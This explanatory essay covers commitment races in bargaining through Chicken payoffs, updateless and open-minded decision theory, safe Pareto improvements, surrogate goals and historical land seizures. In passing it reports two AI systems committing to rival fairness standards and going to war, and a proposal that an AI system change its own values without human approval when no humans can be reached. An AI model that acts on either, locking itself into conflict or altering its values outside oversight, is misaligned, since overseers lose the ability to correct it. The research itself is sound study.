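DiGiovanni objects that Yudkowsky's policy solves the whole problem only if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as a best reply to the agent's. He finds neither plausible, since the other side has the same reason as the agent not to let its policy depend on its opponent's. A might decide that a driver who compromises whenever this avoids a crash will lose bargaining power, and so commit to a large demand regardless of what anyone else has committed to. If B says "I have committed to refusing, so you should ask for less", A can answer "I have committed to asking for more, so you should refuse less."

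Martín Soto, another researcher who has worked on updateless choice, pointed out that A could go further by finding out what B considers fair and punishing B in proportion to how far this is from A's own standard. B's best reply would then be to adopt A's standard. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to reward an opponent for being one step more sophisticated. Soto replied that this refusal is based on a view of fair play that other agents may not share. Refusing also harms the refuser, even if it harms the opponent more.

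The symmetry would do no harm if both drivers knew that they reasoned identically, since neither could then demand more without the other doing the same. DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be this similar, because they may have to bargain before they are very capable. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may describe the situation differently or have learned from different opponents. Two updateless drivers who each refuse to let the other's demand affect their choice are playing the simultaneous game again, and each will go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

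Still, an argument that both sides can use may not benefit them equally. Suppose 20% of drivers always swerve, a few always throw away the wheel, and the rest toss the coin but swerve 97% of the time when an opponent has no wheel. The committed drivers gain from those who always swerve, but they crash whenever they meet each other. In this population, a driver benefits from throwing away the wheel only if fewer than about 1 driver in 200 does it. Fair drivers do not have this problem because their demands are compatible. DiGiovanni also expects aggressive demands to be uncommon for this reason. But in a race, drivers act on a guess about the population, and a driver who guesses that only 1 in 1,000 is committed will throw away the wheel.

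Targets can also cooperate. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Drivers could try something similar. Suppose A throws away the wheel once against a driver who always swerves, and gains 3. Later drivers hear about it and refuse to toss the coin with A, so both randomize. If A commits again, they swerve too rarely for A to gain from it. A and the other driver each lose about 2.05 whenever the coin is refused, so two refusals outweigh A's original gain. But every driver would rather leave the punishing to someone else, so the group needs some way to bind its members.

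The group's voting rule matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies negotiations in which several players can each declare that they will reject anything below some threshold. There is always an equilibrium that wastes some of what they are dividing if everyone has to agree, but no such equilibrium if a majority can decide, probably because the others can go ahead without a player who asks for too much. Giving every member a veto is therefore risky for targets that want to stand together.

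Aggressors can also cooperate. Dai imagined a top tier of reasoners who cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else they can. Suppose drivers who throw away their wheels can recognize each other beforehand, and toss the coin instead of crashing when they meet. Joining them becomes worthwhile once they reach a certain share of all drivers, even if nobody always swerves. That share depends on how often the other drivers give way.

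| Other drivers give way | Joining the group pays once its share of drivers exceeds |
|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 2.5% |
| 90% of the time | 37% |
| half the time | 49% |
| never | 50% |

Giving way 97% of the time deters a lone driver but offers little protection against an organized group. Each member loses only 0.15 by committing against an outsider, while an outsider loses almost 6 by meeting a member instead of a fair driver. If B expects to meet such groups, it should give way less often than the concession formula allows.

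Opinion is divided on whether commitment races can be left to future AI systems to solve. An online essay from April 2025 called them a technical problem that superintelligent AI could easily solve. DiGiovanni would leave much of the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable future systems, but wants safeguards against clashes in place before those systems start making commitments. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on one kind of safeguard, safe Pareto improvements.

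### Two ideas of fairness

Two fair-minded agents can also clash if they disagree about what is fair. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues produced such a disagreement in laboratory experiments around 1980, which Crawford (2013) summarizes in *Behavioural Economics*. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. One person's prize was $5 and the other's was $20. If they did not agree by a deadline, neither got anything.

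An equal division of the tickets is one obvious standard. Another is equal expected winnings, which gives 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize and 20 to the person with the $20 prize, so that each expects $4. Suppose the $20 player believes in equal tickets and the $5 player believes in equal money. Each gives way to an offer it thinks unfair just often enough that the other side doesn't gain by making it. (The figures below are for the exact limit, so real acceptance rates would be slightly lower.)

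| Proposal | Chance of acceptance | $5 player averages | $20 player averages | Tickets lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 player proposes 80 for itself | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| $20 player proposes 50 each | 40% | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| $5 player proposes 65 for itself | 76.9% | 50 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| $20 player proposes 35 for itself | 57.1% | 37.1 | 20 | 42.9 |

If a coin decides who makes the proposal and each player proposes what it considers fair, they lose almost half of the tickets. If they meet halfway, at 65 and 35, they still lose about a third. These are large losses for players trying to be fair, although refusing outright would lose them all the tickets.

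A proposer could avoid the loss by offering what the responder considers fair. The $5 player averages 50 tickets by demanding 80, and would be certain of 50 by proposing an equal division. The rule is meant to work this way when only the responder's standard counts. But if proposers always adopt the responder's standard, responders have a reason to develop standards that favor themselves. A proposer who sees this may insist on its own standard, and then the tickets are lost.

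Players in Roth's experiments failed to agree in 8% to 33% of cases, depending on the conditions. Disagreement was most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they were unsure what the other knew. When each player knew only their own prize, almost everyone agreed on 50 tickets each. In one version, only the $20 player knew both prizes. That player usually kept quiet, and most $5 players accepted an equal division, even though many said they suspected unfair treatment.

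How bad a clash is in Chicken depends mostly on whether a driver has committed to an action or to a policy. In the earlier comparison of fairness standards, A valued winning at 10 and B at 5, so A won every time under the Nash standard and 7 times in 11 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard. Suppose A believes in Nash and throws away the wheel, while B believes in Kalai–Smorodinsky and gives way about 96.4% of the time, so they crash roughly once in 27 meetings. A averages 6, the same as under B's standard, but B averages −4.6 instead of 1.2. Graded refusal can soften a clash only while at least one driver can still swerve. If B had also thrown away its wheel, they would crash every time, as in Kokotajlo's story of the two AI systems.

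### What B can safely learn

Soto describes a trade-off underlying commitment races. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others may exploit that dependence. If B watches A and goes straight only when A is going to swerve, B never crashes, but A can make it give way every time. If B ignores what A does, A can't manipulate it, but B will sometimes crash into a driver who was never going to swerve. Soto argues that B can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything B had learned, including the facts it meant to ignore.

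Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because its policy already specifies how to respond to each thing it might learn. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must decide in advance which information should affect its actions, and that it makes this decision using early beliefs that may be wrong. He does not expect greater intelligence to solve this problem. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves, and Soto thinks bargaining with equally capable agents is more like playing the copy.

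How bad the trade-off is depends on what B is trying to learn. Suppose 5% of opponents are unresponsive, meaning they throw away the wheel whatever B does. B averages −1 if it swerves for everyone without a wheel and −3.1 if it never swerves. If B could identify the unresponsive drivers and swerve only for them, it would average 1.85. Other drivers might then throw away the wheel and pretend to be unresponsive, but they gain only if they fool B more than 97.1% of the time. So even a rather poor test is safe to use, as long as B seldom mistakes an unresponsive driver for a pretender.

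The test does not help against a driver who cultivated real recklessness years ago so that people would give way. B correctly believes that this driver is reckless, but B still rewards the commitment by giving way.

### Changing a policy after a new idea

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibility at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded one works out what it should have believed at the start if it had thought of the new possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best given those beliefs.

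They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. The predictor knows how the other driver, Alice, will respond. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 in a crash. A normal predictor makes the best reply to Alice's policy, so she plans always to go straight and expects the predictor to swerve. When she sees the predictor go straight, she realizes for the first time that it might be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight whatever she does.

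Alice asks what probability *p* she should have given to a crazy predictor before the game began. Always going straight would have been worth −10*p*, and swerving for a predictor that goes straight would have been worth −1, so she should now swerve if *p* is above 1 in 10. But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight, which gives her the idea that it might be crazy, and she swerves.

Macé and his colleagues show that no rule can always choose the best policy under the agent's revised beliefs and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. In the first, the agent always follows the best policy under its revised beliefs. In the second, it does the same unless that would let someone exploit the change of mind, in which case it keeps the old policy. The table shows what happens if Alice decides that she should have given a crazy predictor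 a 20% probability.

| Alice's rule | Response to a predictor that goes straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy by revised beliefs | Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Avoid exploitation | Goes straight | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the rule that lets Alice swerve, even though a normal predictor can exploit it. A critic replied that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because opponents will take advantage of it. This is correct under Alice's original beliefs, since she was certain the predictor was normal. Under her revised beliefs, sticking to the old plan loses more value than revoking it. Allowing in advance for "something I haven't thought of" would make her more cautious about committing, but it would not determine what she should do once she has a specific new possibility in mind.

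Alice's choice is stark partly because she considers only two policies, always swerving and always going straight. With the payoffs used for A and B, a driver who gives way 97% of the time does better than one who always swerves, unless about half of all opponents are unresponsive. If B realizes that some drivers are simply reckless, it can usually keep giving way 97% of the time, and responsive drivers gain nothing by leading it to that conclusion.

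But open-mindedness does not end the race. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded if others would respond better to a closed-minded one, for example because a fixed policy is easier to predict. The agent then again has an incentive to stop thinking early. The AI researcher Abram Demski defended the open-minded approach in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Soto sees the approach as a way to find safer commitments within the trade-off, but doubts that it removes the trade-off.

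Open-mindedness could still have prevented the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems if neither had thought of the other's standard of fairness. When they met, they could have asked what they would have committed to had they known about both standards. DiGiovanni accepts that open-mindedness helps with this kind of oversight. He is more worried about two agents that knew about both standards from the start, where each committed to its own because it expected the other to give way.

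## Limiting the harm when neither side gives way

Once A has thrown away the wheel and B has drawn "go straight", the crash benefits neither driver. The prospect of it was meant to deter A from committing, and it has failed. But if A knows beforehand that the drivers will soften the crash, A has less reason to keep the wheel. Any method of limiting the harm must therefore prevent more harm when neither side gives way than it adds by making that outcome more common.

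### Undoing a commitment

Schelling notes that both sides want to undo a threat that has failed but disagree about how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome. A threatener that has staked its reputation can't back down without a reason why this case does not count, and the other side can help supply one.

One side can help the other back out of a commitment through what Schelling calls casuistry. It may show the other side that its commitment was not quite what it thought, or blur the commitment until observers cannot tell whether it has been kept. A union that has promised its members a raise in line with "productivity" can accept a range of figures, depending on how it measures the term. If the company offers fringe benefits that nobody can convert exactly into a wage, the union can settle for less than the wage it named. The company should also avoid treating the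 concession as a sign of weakness, since the union will not concede if it expects the company to use the concession against it in the next negotiation.

These methods suit commitments that rest on words and reputation. Nobody can reinterpret a missing steering wheel, but the car may still have brakes, so B can offer to stop if A does. Suppose both drivers then get 0, as if both had swerved. If A knows that B always makes this offer after refusing to swerve, A expects 4.85 from committing against a B who gives way 97% of the time, but only 2 from the coin. To deter A, B would have to give way less than 40% of the time. A visible way out does help B by making the commitment harder to believe. But Schelling advises threateners to leave themselves as little room for judgment as possible, so a careful opponent will also remove the brakes.

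### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang, proposed on an online forum, lets drivers catch the wheel after throwing it. Players register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, during which the player can withdraw it. If that time is one minute, a game of Chicken could go like this.

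1. At 0:01, A registers a commitment to go straight. At 0:02, B registers the same commitment, without having seen A's.
2. Before its minute is up, each driver sends the authority a scrambled version of its final decision, which nobody can read yet and the driver cannot change.
3. B's minute ends later, so B may make its decision depend on A's. B's decision is "withdraw if A does not". A may not make its decision depend on B's.
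4. When both minutes are over, the drivers reveal their decisions. A has kept its commitment, so B's lapses and B swerves.

Without the scrambling, each driver would race to announce that it would not withdraw. For the same reason, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so A gains nothing by showing its decision to B in private. Even the timing of a message could reveal A's decision, because an early message suggests that A does not intend to withdraw, so the drivers may have to wait for part of the minute before sending anything. A could still get around these measures by stating its decision publicly and paying a trusted firm to scramble and submit it.

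The rules are meant to leave only the race to register, but that race still decides who wins. If each driver is equally likely to be first, each averages 2, as with the coin. If A is always a fraction of a second faster, A always gets 5 and B always gets −1, so the protocol makes it safer to exploit B. B could apply its usual rule and keep its own commitment 3% of the time, but then some meetings would end in a crash again.

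An extra rule lets the drivers bargain when the hasty result is bad for both. In the proposal's example, swerving ruins the paint on B's car, so B loses 20, while A gets 10 from winning. B offers a deal in which both cars stop, B publicly calls A the braver driver, and B pays A 1. A then gets 11 and B gets −1. But A could reject the offer and hold out for a better one until time runs out, so the players need a deadline for offers.

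The hardest problem is probably that nobody has to use the authority. A driver who wants to commit at once can still throw the steering wheel out of the window. The protocol works only if registering with the authority is easier or more convincing than committing elsewhere, and players who already have an advantage will resist it.

### Replacing the crash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes changing what happens if both sides insist. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever bargaining positions they hold. It is "safe" because this holds without anyone having to predict who would have won.

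In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it.

- If both send troops to claim it, they fight a war, and each gets −3.
- If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0.
- If neither claims it, each gets 1.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only a leader if they decide to claim the desert. Two rival leaders do not start a war, so each country gets 1 if both claim it, but the countries tell the commissions to treat that outcome as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should decide in the same way. Each country's order applies only if the other gives a matching one, which the countries can arrange with programs that read each other.

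The same idea works in Chicken if A and B own the cars and hire drivers. Each driver writes "straight" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and the cars follow these choices unless both drivers write "straight". In that case, the cars run into a soft barrier instead of each other, and each owner loses 10 instead of 100. The drivers' contracts still penalize them as if each owner had lost 100.

If the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, they both choose "straight" about once in 430 meetings, as before, but each owner's average rises from −0.05 to 0.16. If instead A's driver always wins, the barrier is never used and neither owner loses anything by agreeing to it.

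The penalty in the contracts is essential because, in the mixed equilibrium, a softer crash leaves both owners worse off if the drivers respond to it. If the drivers treated the collision as a loss of 10, each would go straight 5/14 of the time, or about 36%. They would hit the barrier in roughly one meeting in eight, and each owner would average −0.36.

Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the substitution may not work in an actual game of Chicken. The winner's reward is admiration for having taken a grave risk, and his friends may stop admiring him when they hear about the barrier.

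### When the drivers know that the crash is soft

Suppose A drives its own car, knows about the barrier, and decides whether to throw away the wheel. The table shows what happens at different probabilities that B gives way.

| Each driver's loss in a collision | B gives way | A gets by committing | B gets when A commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| 10 | 97% of the time | 4.55 | −1.27 |
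| 10 | 79% of the time | 1.85 | −2.89 |
| 1 | never | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the barrier helps both drivers if A was going to commit anyway. But every responsive opponent now gains by committing too, so B gets −1.27 in every meeting, which is worse than if it always swerved.

B can fix this by giving way 79% of the time. A then gets the same payoff from committing as it did before the barrier, and B loses about 1 less per committed opponent. The barrier alone is therefore not a safe Pareto improvement when A knows about it, because B can end up worse off unless B also changes how often it gives way.

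In the last row, B does no worse by refusing than by swerving, so B can refuse every time and A has no reason to commit. But an A determined to commit would get −1 instead of the 1.85 it got without the barrier, so it would not agree to such a soft collision on these terms.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for improvements that work even when the players know the true payoffs. The new game must have the same structure as the old one, so each player's payoffs can be shifted or stretched together, but no single outcome can change by itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, imagine a friend who decides which of two versions of Chicken two people will play. In one version, each payoff is double its counterpart in the other, plus 4. This makes every outcome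 in the example better for both players, so the friend should choose that version without guessing who will win.

A and B cannot improve their game in this way by paying each other. When one of them wins, their payoffs already add up to 4, the highest possible total, so neither the winner's 5 nor the loser's −1 can rise unless the other's payoff falls. If the 5 and −1 must stay fixed, A and B cannot stretch or shift the payoff scale, so the −100 must stay fixed too.

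Payments can help if one driver values winning more. Suppose A values winning at 10. Whenever B should win according to the slips, the drivers can let A win instead and have A pay B 6. B still gets 5, and A gets 4 instead of −1. A's other payoffs can move toward 10 in the same proportion, which halves A's loss from a crash. B's payoffs stay the same, so A gets the whole gain and B has no particular reason to agree.

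Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve the symmetric game by bringing in an outsider. The drivers fill in their slips, but whatever they write, one car goes straight and the other swerves, so nobody crashes. Payments then give each driver the payoff their written choices would have produced, and the surplus goes to an outsider who has bought the right to it. If both drivers write "straight", they have 4 between them and each must end up with −100, so they pay the outsider 204. An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium would pay up to about 4.1 for this right. The drivers split the price, and each averages 2 overall.

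This does not make commitment more attractive, because a driver who insists and meets a refusal still loses 100. But the drivers must not commit before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to clash often. The price must also stay secret until they fill in their slips, so that neither learns anything from it. If nobody will buy, two pairs of drivers can swap their surpluses. The scheme assumes that a payment can hurt as much as the crash would, which is doubtful if the crash would kill someone.

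### A harmless target

A surrogate goal is something extra that an agent is made to care about so that others threaten it instead of what the agent's owner cares about. Suppose a racketeer demands 20 from a shopkeeper whose shop is worth 100. The racketeer would lose 10 through trouble with the police if he burned the shop, and 9 if he burned a cardboard model of it in the street. The shopkeeper leaves the decision to an agent that also cares about the model and gives in to either threat 30% of the time.

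| Threat | Racketeer averages | Shopkeeper averages |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the shop | −1 | −76 |
| Burn the model | −0.3 | −6 |

Neither threat is profitable, so a responsive racketeer makes neither. A racketeer who will make a threat anyway does better by threatening the model, and that choice saves the shopkeeper 70 on average.

The agent must consider how much it would cost the racketeer to carry out the threat. If burning the model cost him only 1, giving in 30% of the time would bring him 5.3 per threat, which would encourage racketeers to make cardboard models and threaten to burn them. DiGiovanni calls the required condition "concession equivalence" in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026). Under this condition, the agent gives in to a threat against the surrogate as often as it would to an equally believable threat against the real target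 that cost the threatener slightly more to carry out. An agent that responds to threats in this way does not need to change its preferences in general.

If the racketeer suspects that the agent wouldn't mind the model burning, he will threaten the shop instead. The agent can make up for some of this doubt by responding to a threat against the model as it would to a real threat that is noticeably harder to carry out. Threatening the model then spares the racketeer more effort, which gives him more reason to take the risk that the agent doesn't care about it.

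DiGiovanni notes that an agent arguably has to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. If the shopkeeper decides how firmly to bargain after arranging for threats to target a cardboard model of the shop, he may take a harder line than he would have dared with the shop at risk. An agent that already cares about the model has something to lose when it decides how firmly to bargain.

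Only the threatened side has to change its goals for this to work. But a side that can make a binding commitment on its own might be tempted to commit to winning instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people often retaliate against commitments that leave them worse off, but have good reason to welcome one that doesn't.

### When each side has reason to agree

Everyone gains if all parties adopt the same safe Pareto improvement and change nothing else about how they bargain. Each may still hesitate, because the other side might bargain harder once it knows that conflict will be less costly. DiGiovanni describes two standards that would rule this out:

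- Participation independence: an agent demands the same as it would if the other side had not joined.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent demands the same as it would if it had known, before settling its demands, that the other side would not join.

A meets the first standard if it would throw away the wheel even if this B had not agreed to the barrier. But A may fail the second if it threw the wheel away because it expected most drivers to have agreed to barriers. B would want to guard against drivers who fail either standard. The second standard is harder to check because it concerns what A believed when it planned, and researchers have not settled whether it is necessary.

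Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. When both slips say "straight", either "A wins" or "B wins" is better for both owners than a crash, so Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest accepting whichever the other side proposes, provided that no further safe improvement on it is possible. In a symmetric game, a symmetric choice such as the coin may also stand out. In tests on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements much more common but also harder to agree on, because players can use payments to shift gains from one to the other.

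*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that renegotiate. Such a program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes an outcome better than the conflict, and they accept it if their proposals match. Under fairly mild assumptions about beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. Each also gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In Chicken that payoff is −1, which a player gets by swerving alone.

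B cannot offer this guarantee to everyone, because a driver would then have nothing to lose by going straight. Going straight would bring the driver either 5 or −1, and swerving would bring either 0 or −1. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms has this flaw because it offers the guarantee unconditionally. B should offer the guarantee only to drivers who would not bargain harder because of it. To check this, B has to know exactly what the other program would have done in a situation that never arose, and the theory currently assumes that B can find out.

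Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the argument. A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default instructions but may not be better than every other instruction an owner could give. If A can decide what its driver cares about, A could tell the driver to treat a collision as harmless. That driver would never swerve, so the instruction would commit A to going straight, just as throwing away the steering wheel would.

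The April 2026 agenda leaves many of these questions open, including whether the results survive when one side commits first and whether surrogate goals could avoid the need to verify what a program would have done. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

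The agenda also includes tests of whether AI models recommend commitments that would prevent such improvements later. In April, DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page has since listed plans for a 2027 agenda.

### When the prize has gone

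All of these devices replace harm that has not happened yet. Once the gunman has grabbed the wallet, the only harm left to replace is the fight that would follow if the owner chased him. The two could agree on a less harmful substitute. DiGiovanni gives the example of a simulated war whose result both sides agree to honor, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent. But the gunman has no reason to risk the wallet in a substitute fight unless he expects the owner to chase him otherwise.

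The owner would have to make the agreement before the grab, and it would have to hold despite the temptation to grab anyway. The two countries in the desert example face this problem. If one sends only its leader and the other sends troops, the armed country gets 5 and the unarmed one gets −5. An order to leave the army at home is therefore safe only if it lapses when the other country starts to raise an army, and only if that leaves enough time to respond.

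## Checking the design against evidence

Whether B should give way 97% of the time, 90% of the time or never depends on how many other drivers commit regardless of what B does, how much the rest care about expected resistance, and how often refusing ends in a crash. So far B has had to guess all three. Nobody has measured them for drivers, but political scientists have measured something similar for states, and experimenters have studied for decades how people respond to low offers.

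### How states take land

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describes three ways a state can get a neighbor's land, which match the three ways a gunman can get a wallet. It can defeat the neighbor, as Iraq did in Kuwait in 1990. It can threaten war until the neighbor hands the land over, as Germany did with the Sudetenland in 1938. Or it can occupy a limited area and bet that the neighbor will not fight to get it back, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014.

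Altman then counted how often each method worked. *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, a summary of his 2017 article, lists 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, against 13 public threats that led the other side to cede territory. (An earlier count that stopped at 2015 had 105 and 12.) The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* quotes Altman's figures from 1945 onward as 82 seizures and two cessions under threat, which leaves 30 and 11 for the earlier period. The ratio of seizures to successful threats therefore rose from roughly three to one before 1945 to about forty to one since then.

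The count leaves out attempts to conquer whole countries. It includes a threat only if a state made it publicly and gained land as a result, so it misses land that a government gave up after a private threat from a stronger neighbor. It also records how land changed hands, not how well each method works. If states had made only 15 public threats and 13 had succeeded, threats would have been rare but very effective.

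Altman attributes the gap mostly to credibility. A state that threatens gets nothing until the other side believes it, while a state that grabs land already has it and needs to be believed only to keep it. A grab can also benefit from surprise, which a threat can't because it has to be announced. The grabber can choose an area small enough that the owner would rather lose it than go to war. *Salami Tactics* (2021) notes that the owner is then the one who has to start the fighting, as with the wallet.

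Other totals differ because they use different definitions. A speaker on the U.S. Army War College podcast *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* says there have been 65 limited seizures since 1945. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest of all sizes between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book, large conquests have become less common while small seizures have continued. States used to tend to start a war and then occupy large territories, but now they more often occupy a small one and then try to avoid a war.

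Since 1945, states seizing territory have also tended to choose places without a garrison. This suggests that they consider how much resistance they will meet, at least when they choose the target. We cannot tell from this pattern how many would have given up the idea altogether if every target had been guarded. Datasets do not record seizures that never happened because the defender looked determined, so B cannot get the number it most needs, the share of opponents who commit regardless, from any of these counts.

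### How often a seizure leads to war

Islands are the clearest case. Altman found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, with some islands seized more than once, and only one seizure led to war. The exception was in April 1982, when Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain and Britain sent a fleet to recover them. About 900 people died before the Argentine forces surrendered, ten weeks after the seizure.

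Crimea was far larger than the Falklands. Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, but suffered one casualty, according to the War College podcast. So the value of what the grabber takes does not reliably predict whether the owner will fight. Britain could retake its islands without risking an invasion of Britain, while Ukraine had a new government and faced a much stronger Russian army across the border. Giving way did not make Ukraine much safer, since Russia invaded the rest of the country eight years later. Whether a seizure counts as having "led to war" can therefore depend on how many years afterward are included.

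The rate of one war in 36, about 3%, combines how often owners refused with how often refusal led to fighting, so it can't be used as the chance that refusing ends in disaster. If only Britain tried to recover its island by force, the chance that a forcible refusal led to war was 100%, but if ten owners tried, it was 10%.

The figure is easier to interpret from the grabber's side. If a state has A's payoffs in Chicken and the other side gives way 35 times in 36, the first state averages 35/36 × 5 − 100/36, or about 2.08, just above the 2 it would get from the coin. The payoffs are made up, but they show that even rare wars can remove most of the gain from seizing islands. The sample is also too small to show whether the true rate of war is above or below about 3%, where B's decision in Chicken changes. If the 36 seizures were independent, a single war would be consistent with a true rate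 anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%.

Altman also notes that no third party has fired a shot in the last century to defend the victim of an island grab. An agent should probably give little weight to an ally's promise in this setting.

Threatening to take the prize back has a poor record too. Existing datasets contain ten cases in which a state tried to reverse a fait accompli by threatening force, and only one of the threats worked. States that grab land have usually convinced themselves beforehand that nobody will fight for it, and they are slow to change their minds, so they are the opponents least likely to believe the owner's threat. This record supports Schelling's advice to act before the other side commits.

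An owner has options besides attacking and giving up. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan might occupy the smaller ones that were still empty. Japan would then have something to bargain with, and China would have to decide whether to start the fighting. Chicken has no equivalent, because a driver who throws away the steering wheel leaves nothing for the other driver to take.

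### Why a state grabs instead of bargaining

Ahmer Tarar built a formal model to explain why a state would seize land when both sides could do better by making a deal. The model depends on the expectation Jackson described, that the defender will strengthen its defenses if given time.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can prevent a deal. A challenger values a province at 10. Seizing it would cost the challenger 2 today, while it is unguarded, and 9 once the defender has stationed troops there.

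1. If the challenger seizes the province today, it gains 8.
2. If it agrees to talk, the defender can use the time to bring in troops. Seizing the province would then gain the challenger only 1, so the defender has to offer it only slightly more than that.
3. The challenger can see this in advance, so it seizes the province today.

Any agreement that gave the challenger a little more than 8 would have suited both sides, since the defender would have kept the rest. But the defender can't credibly promise to leave the province unguarded while they talk.

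An agent should therefore put a tougher policy into force before announcing it. If B announces in March that from June it will stop yielding to drivers without steering wheels, it gives other drivers a reason to throw their wheels away before then.

Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, extends this kind of reasoning to cases where one side is growing stronger. Earlier theory predicted that a rising state would challenge a declining one only when the two were almost equal. In Hastey's model, any shift in power can lead a dissatisfied rising state to seize something if the downsides of the seizure are small enough. Hastey compares the South China Sea, where China did seize disputed territory, with the East China Sea, where it did not. This comparison is a weak test of the model because the two disputes differ in many ways, including which countries China would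 have had to face.

Altman and Lee (2022) offer a different explanation, which poses a bigger problem for a designer. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* argues that the material and ethnic value of disputed land explains little about why states have fought over it since 1945. It argues that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that these attempts often stem from the career incentives of military officers.

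If that is right, the agent may be using the wrong payoffs. The concession formula depends on what the other side gets when the agent refuses, and for a country that might be a costly war. But an officer who leads a bold raid may win a promotion even if the country later has to withdraw. That officer could prefer a refused seizure to no seizure, in which case no concession probability would deter the raid, just as none deters hostage takers who want publicity. The agent can still try to influence whoever promotes the officer. It should also be wary of treating a government as a single opponent whose payoffs follow from the national interest.

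### Do small forces deter a seizure?

A tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to kill its soldiers. Schelling's example was the West Berlin garrison of about 12,000 Western allied troops, 7,000 of them American. They were too few to stop the Soviet army, but "bluntly, they can die", he wrote, and in a way that would force their governments to respond.

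In Chicken, a tripwire is meant to change B's best reply. A government might prefer giving up a distant city to fighting for it. But once its soldiers have died there, giving up the city would do the government more harm at home and abroad, so fighting may become the better option. The tripwire works if this added harm is large enough and the attacker knows it.

Altman considers tripwires "often the best policy tool" for deterring faits accomplis, with West Berlin as the precedent. But he notes that deploying one can provoke the other side and is itself a kind of fait accompli. He adds that troops from a minor ally may not be enough, while American troops may not be worth the risk. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, more confidently predicts that even a small force ties the hands of the government that sent it, because nationalism makes the public demand a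 response.

Reiter and Poast (2021) disagree in *The Truth About Tripwires*. They doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably produce a demand for war, and they argue that an attacker may go ahead even if such deaths would produce one.

On their first point, the historical evidence for tripwires is mixed at best. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not call for a larger intervention, and in both cases the troops eventually left. By October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and recruitment to the navy fell by 15%.

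Researchers have also tested the idea with surveys. Michael Tomz asked people about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting, but people can disapprove of a leader who backs down without wanting a war. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) examined attacks on troops stationed abroad more directly and found that they raised Americans' support for escalation only modestly. The pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023), based on further survey experiments, concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

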